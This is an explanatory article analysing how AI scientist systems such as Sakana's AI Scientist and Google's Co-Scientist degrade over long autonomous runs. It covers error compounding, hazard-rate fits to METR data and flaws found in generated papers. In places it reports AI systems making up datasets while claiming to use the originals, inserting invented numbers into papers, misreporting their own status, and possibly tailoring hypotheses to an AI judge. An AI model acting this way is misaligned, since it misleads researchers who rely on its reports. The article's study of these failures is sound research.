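# How end-to-end AI scientist systems degrade over extended autonomous runs

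## AI scientist systems and what it means for a run to degrade

An AI scientist system is a program built on large language models that carries out several stages of a research project without a person directing each step. The most ambitious systems start from a broad question and produce a finished paper. By June 2026, *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) had registered 139 public code repositories and 101 papers, including working agents, benchmarks and software libraries. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the makers of these systems say their products can review literature, devise hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and produce new findings, "with varying degrees of autonomy".

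The work usually follows the order of a human project. The system retrieves papers, proposes an idea, and plans which data and method to use and what to compare the method with. It writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until an experiment finishes. It then analyses the output, draws the figures and drafts a paper. Many systems add a review stage, in which a language model grades the draft and either accepts it or sends the work back.

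Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a bad idea or a broken experiment affects later stages unless something stops it. Of the 139 repositories in Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin's registry, 48 accept or reject results with a program (for example, using a test score), 33 rely on a language model's judgment, 19 combine the two, and 39 have no acceptance check. Some of those 39 are libraries or lists with nothing to accept, so fewer than 39 working systems lack a check.

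Most of the systems that produce a full manuscript run experiments only in software. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines long-horizon autonomous discovery more strictly, as several full cycles of hypothesis, experimental design, physical execution, interpretation and revision, with minimal human help and records good enough to reproduce the work. A program that trains neural networks overnight doesn't meet the physical requirement. The requirement for several cycles still applies, and in the second cycle the program has to build on what it found in the first.

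### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model on its own only generates text from text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as running a file or searching for a paper. The software executes the request and appends the result to the text, from which the model generates its next request. This software, including its stages, memory and checks, is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish, although past some point more scaffolding makes things worse. Any result about a long run is therefore about the model and scaffold together.

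The model's only information about the run is the text it is given. The context window limits the length of that text, and a research run of many hours can exceed the limit with log files, papers and code. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older text with a summary. A scaffold can also give parts of the work to subagents, which have their own context windows and return a short report instead of everything they read. Another option is to save notes in files for the model to look up later.

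All of these remedies withhold some information from the model, which can be harmful. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which compaction silently erases safety constraints that the agent received at the start. A summariser that keeps whatever is relevant to the task may drop a rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it. A scientific rule, such as a ban on tuning a method against the data held back for the final test, could plausibly be lost in the same way. But compaction can also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that cut the peak amount of text by 26–54% and improved success on several benchmarks.

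A long run needs coherence, meaning that the goal, instructions, earlier decisions and earlier results all stay in force. A large context window does not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues point to a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, and the collapses showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up.

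Wang and colleagues list several measures of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to the outside world, participating agents and sessions. A run can be long by one of these measures and short by another. Another measure is the time a human expert would need for the same task, which describes the task rather than the run. The distinction matters because failure can make a run longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failed attempts can stretch a task of twenty operations into eighty. The observation that longer runs fail more often therefore does little to show that length causes failure, since some of those runs are long because they were already failing.

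### Three ways to fail late

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, independently of everything that came before, and suppose that any error ruins the result. Then

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each step is e = 1%, a run has a 36.6% chance of reaching step 100 without an error and a 13.4% chance of reaching step 200. Step 200 is exactly as reliable as step 1, but a longer run has more chances to go wrong, which can make the system look as if it is getting worse.

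If e rises to 3% for the second hundred steps, the chance of a clean run at step 200 is 0.99^100 × 0.97^100, or 1.7%. Unlike the run with a constant 1%, this run degrades in the strict sense, because its later steps are more likely to go wrong than its earlier ones.

A fault at the start of a run can look like degradation over the run. If a system picked an unusable experimental design at its first step in 63.4% of runs and then executed perfectly, its chance of a sound result would be the same at any run length. But if nobody examined the design until the paper was finished, the failure would show up at the end.

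| Error rate | No error by step 100 | No error by step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 36.6% | 13.4% |
| 1%, then 3% from step 101 | 36.6% | 1.7% |
| 63.4% at the first step, then none | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Anyone who looked only at step 100 could not tell these systems apart.

Faults often enter a run early and show symptoms late. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These figures call for some caution because a language model annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, it placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

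In one of their examples, from outside that sample, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had gone wrong before the waiting began, but a reader who saw only those last 81 turns might well conclude that the agent had lost track of its task.

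### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every step as equally hard and every error as fatal. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, which can greatly increase the share of runs that avoid irreversible failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs have not failed irreversibly after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step, the figure is about 60%. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. In Wang and colleagues' 95 actual failures, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, and no response removed the error. However, a sample containing only failures would leave out any runs that repair had saved.

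Errors also come in bursts, which violates the assumption of independence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, the step after a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong step 40.4% of the time. For agents operating a computer's graphical interface and other applications, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the two software rates fully described how errors occur, the average error rate would climb from 3% to just under 5% within the first few steps and then stay there however long the run lasted, so bursts alone are not quite degradation. Part of the difference between the two rates may also reflect hard tasks, on which any step is more likely to be wrong.

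Measured success rates have fallen both below and above the formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) used Qwen3 30B's 75.8% success rate on short tasks to predict 33.0% on tasks about four times as long. The model achieved 22.2%, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in their errors. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to only 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% predicted by the same calculation, and rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest tasks.

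### Is the failure rate constant?

The best-known attempt to fit the constant case to real agents uses data from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on tasks, mainly in software and related fields, and estimated each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon T is a half-life:

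P(success on a task of human length t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If an agent succeeds half the time at length T, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of T, and the length for 99% about a seventieth. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents recover badly from mistakes.

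A constant half-life implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In METR's paper, however, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a new fit to METR's data that used the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), for the chance of success on a task of length t. The parameter s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate is constant (k = 1), falls as the task goes on (k below 1), or rises (k above 1). The fitted k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time at one length succeeds about 35% of the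 time at twice that length, compared with 25% if the failure rate were constant, but it succeeds less often on shorter tasks than it would with a constant rate.

If that were right, agents would get safer as they went along, the opposite of degradation. But differences in difficulty between tasks can create the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Overall success is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks. The second hour looks far safer than the first because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

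Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that a success curve like the ones METR fits, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help determine whether the rate rises. In the example above, the chance that two separate runs both complete a one-hour task is 41%, the same as the chance that one run completes a two-hour task. This equality indicates a constant failure rate within tasks. If the rate rises, two runs both succeed more often than a single run succeeds at double the length; if it falls, they do so less often.

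When Zhao applied a test of this kind to METR's public records, no model showed a clear fall. In the older of two data releases, all five of the strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, showed a rise when the comparison used runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of five did. But when the analysis included only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models in that release showed a clear rise. The results also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Even a real rise could have another cause, since difficulty for the agent may grow faster than human time does.

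So the direction is unsettled. These analyses also compared whole tasks of different lengths, most of them far shorter than a research project, and did not track how an agent's error rate changed from hour to hour within a run.

### Three questions for the cases

If a failure also occurs in short runs, run length did not create it, though a longer run may give it more opportunities. Fabricating data, for example, does not require a long run. Undark describes a test by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues in which two AI scientist systems apparently made up datasets at times and then reported that they had used the original.

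Testing whether performance worsens with run length requires holding difficulty fixed, because longer projects are usually harder. Comparing an easy afternoon's task with a hard week's task mixes the two effects. A cleaner experiment takes one kind of task, varies only the number of steps, and repeats each length many times. Even then, a step can be wrong just because it starts from a wrong number. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), accuracy per step on simple synthetic tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and errors carried forward could account for much of the drop.

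If an agent contradicts an earlier decision because compaction removed it, restoring that decision should change the behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent was missing something else, such as judgment or a check on its results. Wang and colleagues judged from logs, without rerunning the agents, that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failures, while in 56 the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy. Rewinding a run is also a cruder remedy than restoring one forgotten fact. Still, in 72% of the failures the log already held evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

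## Sakana's AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a machine-learning research system built by Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, with academics at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere. Three papers describe it. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a version that modifies code written by people. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that replaces the human-written code with a search through many experiments. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) covered both versions and reported tests of them with a wider range of models.

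Each run produces one paper and typically takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours. Faults that appear in such a run developed within hours, so the system is a useful baseline for other systems' longer runs.

### Starting from human-written code

Before the template version can begin, a person must supply a short working program that trains a model on a standard dataset, a plotting script, a statement of the research direction and a few seed ideas. A language model then proposes variations on the existing ideas and adds them to a growing archive. Each proposal contains a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. For each idea, the system runs up to ten rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards the idea if it looks too close to published work.

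For a chosen idea, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Aider, an open-source coding assistant built on a language model, edits the program. If an experiment crashes or exceeds its two-hour limit, Aider receives the error and gets up to four more attempts. After each experiment, the model writes notes in a journal, which informs the later experiments and the paper. Aider then writes the paper section by section, with up to 20 rounds of literature search and up to five rounds of fixing errors that stop the document from compiling. A language model reviews the finished paper.

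This version was designed to show the model nearly everything that happens during a run, and *The AI Scientist* reports that Aider sees its execution history at every step. The weakness is more that the system works sequentially. Each edit builds on the code left by the previous one, so later experiments inherit an early flaw unless Aider fixes it. Yamada and colleagues observed that the template version's research was often short-sighted, and designed its successor to explore several lines of work at once.

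### Searching a tree of experiments

The 2025 version starts without code. It searches the literature while drafting proposals that resemble paper abstracts, then builds a tree of experiments. Each node holds one experiment's script, plan, results, figures, error messages and comments from other models.

A language model creates each node by writing a plan and the code for it, which the system then runs. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the saved data and shows the figures to a vision-language model. The system also marks the node as buggy if that model finds a misleading plot or a missing legend. The system then expands several nodes in parallel. Another language model chooses which working nodes to expand based on their metrics, training curves and plots. A child of a buggy node is an attempt to repair it using the stored error, and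 a child of a working node is an attempt to improve the experiment.

An "experiment manager" divides this search into four stages, each with its own tree:

| Stage | Starts from | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | The written idea | Build a minimal prototype | A prototype runs |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Best prototype | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets |
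| Research agenda | Best tuned version | Run the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Best main experiment | Remove or vary parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out |

The system starts the next stage from only one node and abandons the other branches, but it records the settings and ablations it has tried so that it does not repeat them. It also reruns the best experiments with different random seeds to get averages and standard deviations for the paper.

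Each node may run for up to an hour. The 2025 paper lists limits of 15 hours for the whole run and 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes, apparently for the four stages in order. The later *Nature* paper reports that runs typically take from several hours to over 15. In the research-agenda stage, if experiments finish far faster than their allotted time, the system suggests making them more complex. Neither of the last two stages has a stopping rule based on whether the evidence has settled the hypothesis.

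A tree reduces how much context the model needs. To repair a script, it needs the broken script and its error message, not a transcript of the previous ten hours. However, lessons from an abandoned branch may be lost. The writing model also has only indirect access to the experiments. It receives the original idea, summaries of the experiments, the script that drew the final figures, and a vision-language model's descriptions of those figures. It drafts the whole paper in one pass and then revises it. If the summaries omit or garble a detail of the code, the writing model may have no way to recover it.

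In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues kept this design but changed the models. They used Claude Sonnet 4 by default to write code, and OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and criticise the code. The 2025 paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing code and GPT-4o for feedback.

### One successful submission out of three

The team submitted three manuscripts from the tree-search version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative and unexpected results and received 43 submissions, including the team's three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

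One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. The other two manuscripts fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers met the main conference's standard.

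The team did a good deal of selection before the reviewers saw any manuscripts. The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after the team changed the prompt to favour real-world applications. The team chose three ideas, ran each several times with different random seeds, and picked the best manuscript for each. Lu and colleagues say they considered whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the code, results or text.

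The test therefore gives no success rate for runs of the system. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, not what fraction would. The selection also limits what the test can show about the effect of run length. If some runs had degraded halfway through, the team would probably have set those manuscripts aside, and the reviewers would never have seen the problem.

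### Inside the successful paper

The paper tested whether adding a penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar elements, and reported that it did not. Yamada and colleagues then examined the code and found problems that the reviews they summarise do not mention.

The most serious concerned the test data. The paper described its test set as 200 arithmetic expressions "not seen during training". When the team ran the data generator again, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true overlap was probably much larger. The generator picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, so with the two operators that the team used in its check, only 162 different expressions exist. The chance that 1,000 random training examples miss any particular one is

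(161/162)^1000 ≈ 0.2%

Almost every test expression would therefore have appeared in training. The 57% figure comes from counting each distinct test expression once (about 115) and dividing by 200. With four operators instead of two, the overlap would still be around 95%. Such an experiment can hardly measure how a network handles new combinations, whatever its result.

This is data leakage, which other researchers later tested the system for in controlled experiments. Here it comes from one short function that draws the training and test examples from the same small pool without comparing them. The system did not need to remember earlier stages to avoid it.

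The paper also wrongly said that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, which carry information along the sequence. The code applied it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input symbol. This confusion predates the write-up, since the code stores the embeddings in a variable called `hidden_states`. The paper also said that a network with an attention mechanism performed about as well as the baseline, but the figure beside that claim shows the attention network reaching 100% accuracy and clearly beating the baseline.

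The experiments were also much narrower than planned. The original plan was to use two established benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, followed by machine translation, semantic parsing and comparisons with rival methods. The paper used only its own arithmetic expressions. The prompts for the first experiment, the final figures and the paper all included the original plan, but the first prompt also included an instruction to get something simple working and leave sophisticated improvements for later stages. The search may then have kept improving the simple experiment instead of returning to the plan, although the paper does not show when or why the scope shrank.

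### An independent test of the template version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template version on a topic they chose themselves, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. They used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on a dataset of film ratings. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more and attempted all 12.

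The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel. They included micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a well-known training technique, and both seed ideas, which the evaluators knew were not new. Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors the system could not fix, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

The remaining seven experiments became papers of six to eight pages. These cited a median of five works each, and only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained incorrect or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, including one with the placeholder "Conclusions Here". One paper claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. The system's built-in reviewer recommended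 rejecting all seven, but it missed the faults that Beel and colleagues considered most serious.

They also measured how much the program grew at each coding iteration. The template had 6,260 characters, and the seven experiments that ran added these amounts on average:

| Iteration | Average characters added |
|---|---|
| 1 | 529 |
| 2 | 118 |
| 3 | 83 |
| 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 21 |

The evaluation's abstract gives average growth as 8% per iteration, but that figure applies only to the first iteration. Growth also declined more abruptly in most of the experiments than the averages suggest. In four of the seven, the program grew by at most four characters in total after the first iteration.

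A falling curve like this doesn't necessarily show that the agent is getting worse, because a finished program needs no more code and a net character count misses changes such as replacing one number with another. The counts are more informative when combined with what the program did. In one experiment, the system was supposed to test a new form of cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly splitting the data, with the method's main setting, e, at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it left e at 2. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, which made the new one appear superior, although by design the new method can save energy but cannot perform better. The program grew by 818 characters in the first iteration and by none in the next four. The mistake most likely entered with the first edit, and the later iterations didn't correct it.

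This evaluation used one template, one small dataset, one research area and a model from 2024, so its percentages are rough and dated. It did not compare short runs with long ones, but it does show how many faults can arise even when the whole program is about 7,000 characters long, a tiny part of GPT-4o's context window.

### Which of these faults could come from lost context?

The novelty errors occurred before any experiment had run. Beel and colleagues attribute them to a search that matched keywords without combining the papers' contents. The repeated coding failures are also unlikely to be memory failures, because Aider had access to its earlier attempts. It might still have made poor use of a long error log, but then the model would have failed to act on information it had.

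Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures themselves:

- naive or underdeveloped ideas
- incorrect implementations of the main idea
- a lack of deep methodological rigour
- errors in the experimental code
- the same figure in both the main text and the appendix
- hallucinations such as inaccurate citations

Most of these problems can occur within a single stage. Even the duplicate figures, which look like a memory failure, appear in a paper that the tree-search version drafts in one pass. That version's revision prompt includes an instruction to check for duplicates and remove them.

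The errors most likely to come from lost context are facts that were correct in the experiments but wrong in the paper. In the workshop's successful paper, the appendix lists a dropout rate of 0.2 where the code used 0.3, and penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7 where the code used 0.01. One of the unsuccessful papers, on mislabelled training data, describes a learning rate that falls in steps, while the code lowered it along a smooth curve. The same paper reports an accuracy of about 85% where its own figure shows 75%. A writing model that works from summaries could easily make errors like these, but it could also make them with the correct facts in its prompt, as the sentence about the attention network suggests. Rerunning only the write-up, with the experiment code added to the prompt, would help to separate the two explanations. If the wrong settings disappeared, that would mean the summaries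 had caused them.

Even then, the loss would come from a handover between stages, so it could also occur in a two-hour project with the same handover. A longer run would matter only if the summaries got worse as they had more to cover.

The reported limitations of the 2024 system also include similar ideas recurring across runs. Within one batch, the later version's prompt includes the model's earlier proposals and an instruction to propose something different, but a model that starts afresh on the same topic may well land on the same idea. The system's large output came from repeating short projects. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe hundreds of papers in a week, with fixed time limits on each execution. A system that works this way has few earlier conclusions to forget or contradict. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific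 research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's senior authors, hopes for later versions in which each discovery "could build on the system's own prior discoveries".

### The authors' case for improvement

Lu and colleagues accept that the system cannot yet meet the standards of top conferences, or reliably those of workshops, but they expect this to change. Their main evidence comes from an automated reviewer, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, that combines five reviews of a paper into one verdict. They ran the AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and mid-2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Papers from the best recent models approached borderline acceptance for a workshop. They also cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles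 about every seven months, and infer that many coding and debugging problems may soon go away, though they think hallucinations could persist.

The trend is plausible, but the automated reviewer is imprecise. On conference papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the corresponding human error rate was 17%. It judges the PDF of the paper, so it could not directly detect that a data generator had leaked the test set into training. Higher scores could reflect sounder experiments, better writing or both.

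In the second part of their reply, the authors varied the number of experimental nodes in the tree, up to about 30, and averaged the scores of 30 papers at each size. Papers from larger searches scored higher, though the averages stayed between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 out of 10. Larger searches involve more work per run, so this might seem to show that the system does not degrade over longer runs.

But a tree search can improve with length even while its individual steps get worse. In a single chain of work, every step has to succeed. In a search, one good attempt may be enough, provided that the system recognises it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

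P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, this gives 41% after five attempts and 96% after 30. If the system degrades after the fifth attempt, so that each of the remaining 25 has only a 5% chance, the overall chance of success still climbs from 41% to 84%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and real nodes are not independent, because children inherit their parents' code. But the scores of finished papers cannot be used to tell whether the twenty-fifth node was as good as the fifth. That would require plotting the quality of each new node against its place in the run, for searches on the same idea.

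## Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google system that generates scientific hypotheses. A scientist writes a research goal and, at the end of a run (two days, in one case), receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system. The *Nature* version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May 2026 alongside a paper on another multi-agent system, Robin. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. The *Nature* results still come from Gemini 2.0, Google's models of early 2025.

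Co-Scientist runs no experiments. People do the laboratory work after the run ends, so the system cannot have execution failures such as crashed experiment code, test data leaking into training, or misreported measurements of its own. Over a long run, its hypotheses could still become repetitive, drift away from the goal, or score better with the system's own judges without becoming more likely to be true. Its developers also measured something close to the quality of new output at successive points in a run, a measurement that is missing for the AI Scientist.

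### From a goal to a ranked list

The system first turns the scientist's goal into a plan with constraints and criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, for later reviews and comparisons. A Supervisor agent then queues tasks and assigns them to six kinds of specialised agent.

The Generation agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The Reflection agent first reviews the drafts without outside sources and discards obvious failures, then gives the rest a full review with a literature search. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one, or go through the proposed mechanism step by step to find where it would fail.

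The Reflection agent's reviews depend heavily on search. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that had already been published, which should have scored low for novelty. It rated them 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with it.

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, and the Proximity agent maps which ones resemble each other. The Evolution agent then writes new hypotheses based on the best existing ones. It may combine several, simplify one, fill gaps from the literature or try something different. It keeps the originals, so a bad rewrite does damage only if it wins its comparisons. The cycle then repeats, and at the end the Meta-review agent turns the top-ranked hypotheses into an overview for the scientist.

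### How lessons pass from one round to the next

During the run, the Meta-review agent also reads the reviews and debates and summarizes recurring criticisms and reasons for winning or losing. The system appends this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round, without changing the models themselves.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a drug against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. Such a drug must pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not get through, the summary should lead every later review to include this check.

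With this arrangement, no single agent has to keep the whole run in its context window. The system stores its state in a separate memory and can restart from it if a component fails. But the feedback is a summary, so it can omit things, and because every agent receives it, a mistaken lesson could affect both the hypotheses and the reviews meant to catch mistakes. The Generation agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid tailoring hypotheses too closely to past criticisms.

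Feedback helped reviews separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but the benefit was uneven. The team measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better review than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Feedback raised this score from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset that the team constructed, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These tests compared reviews with and without feedback, so they don't show whether the summary gets better or worse after many rounds. That would require comparing summaries from early and late in the same run.

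### The Elo tournament

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. In the standard Elo system, the expected win rate of hypothesis a against hypothesis b is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where R_a and R_b are their ratings. Two hypotheses with the same rating each have an expected win rate of 50%. If a has 1,400 points and b has 1,200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 76%.

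After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, with more points transferred if the result was unexpected. If the maximum transfer is 32 points, a common setting in chess, the favourite in this example gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

A language model decides every match between hypotheses. It compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. The debates reduced the model's bias towards hypotheses based on their position in the prompt. The Ranking agent prioritizes new and top-ranked hypotheses and is more likely to pair similar hypotheses.

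### Ratings rise during a run

To see whether more computing produced better hypotheses, Gottweis and colleagues collected runs on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups in chronological order, then recorded each group's highest rating and the average of its ten highest. Averaged over the 203 goals, both figures rose throughout the run. The trend was the same on a subset of 15 difficult goals, and the team saw no sign of it levelling off.

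This is evidence against one form of degradation. If the judge had considered the best late hypotheses worse than the best early ones, the late ones would have lost to the early ones and ended up with lower ratings. The curves may even understate the improvement, because a hypothesis that arrives near the end has less time to climb from its initial rating of 1,200. However, the curves plot ratings against position within a run, not hours, so they don't show how long the system could continue before the ratings stopped rising.

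Elo ratings are also relative. In the standard system, a match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average stays at 1,200 however good the hypotheses are overall. A 200-point lead means the same expected win rate whether the hypotheses are promising treatments or useless ones.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that debate scores and Elo tournaments reduce to one model grading another. This is more of a concern in Co-Scientist because the agents that write hypotheses receive a summary of what won earlier debates. If the judging model favoured elaborate mechanisms, later hypotheses could win by being more elaborate, and ratings would rise even if the hypotheses were no more likely to hold up in an experiment. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise the Elo rating, but the feedback could still lead the agents to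 tailor hypotheses to the judge.

Late hypotheses also have an advantage because the Evolution agent bases many of them on earlier winners. A trivial rewording of a 1,400-point hypothesis would probably earn about 1,400 points too, so the latest group could outscore the first even if the last few rounds of rewriting had added nothing. Copying alone would not keep raising the highest rating, except by luck, so the steady rise suggests that some later hypotheses were real improvements by the judge's standard. But the curves show only the best hypotheses in each tenth, and the rest could have been getting worse.

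### Checking the ratings against known answers and experts

In the 2025 preprint, Gottweis and colleagues compared ratings with correctness on GPQA. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. So the ratings carry some information about correctness, at least for questions with known answers. Good ranking explains only part of that figure, because the model gets many of these questions right anyway, so a random choice among its answers would often be correct. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether the judge can recognise a good hypothesis about something nobody knows yet.

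The check against expert preference was much smaller. Seven biomedical experts wrote the 15 difficult goals, and for 11 of them they ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models without knowing which system produced each. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst) and the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

Experts gave Co-Scientist an average rank of 2.36 over 11 goals, while random ranking would average 2.5. That is a total of 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. If there were no ties, a randomly ranked system would do at least this well roughly 40% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. They also say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions, and this seems right.

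A larger comparison covered all 15 goals and used four other language models as judges, two from OpenAI and two from Google. All four preferred Co-Scientist, which makes it less likely that the result came from one judge's bias, though different models can share biases. Co-Scientist's ratings also eventually passed those of the experts' "best guess" answers, but these ratings again came from Co-Scientist's own tournament.

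None of these checks compared early and late output from the same run. The experts could have tested the rising curve directly by ranking hypotheses from the first and last tenths of a run without knowing which were which.

### Near-duplicate hypotheses

Co-Scientist is likely to produce near-duplicate hypotheses because its Evolution agent adds new versions of ideas and keeps the old ones, so a successful idea can accumulate several variants. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, groups related ones and helps remove duplicates. The Ranking agent also uses these similarity measurements to help match similar hypotheses against each other, so variants of one idea tend to compete directly.

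Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores were meaningful by comparing them with differences in quality between hypotheses, and found a strong correlation. This supports the map but does not show how much the system repeats itself. They do not report the number of near-duplicates at each stage of a run, so it is unknown whether repetition grows with run length. The Proximity agent's scores could help answer this if they were used to count, for each tenth of a run, how many new hypotheses closely resemble an earlier one.

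Repetition would also affect how to interpret the rising ratings. If the ten best hypotheses in the last tenth were all variants of one idea, their average would count that idea's success ten times.

### What happened in the laboratory

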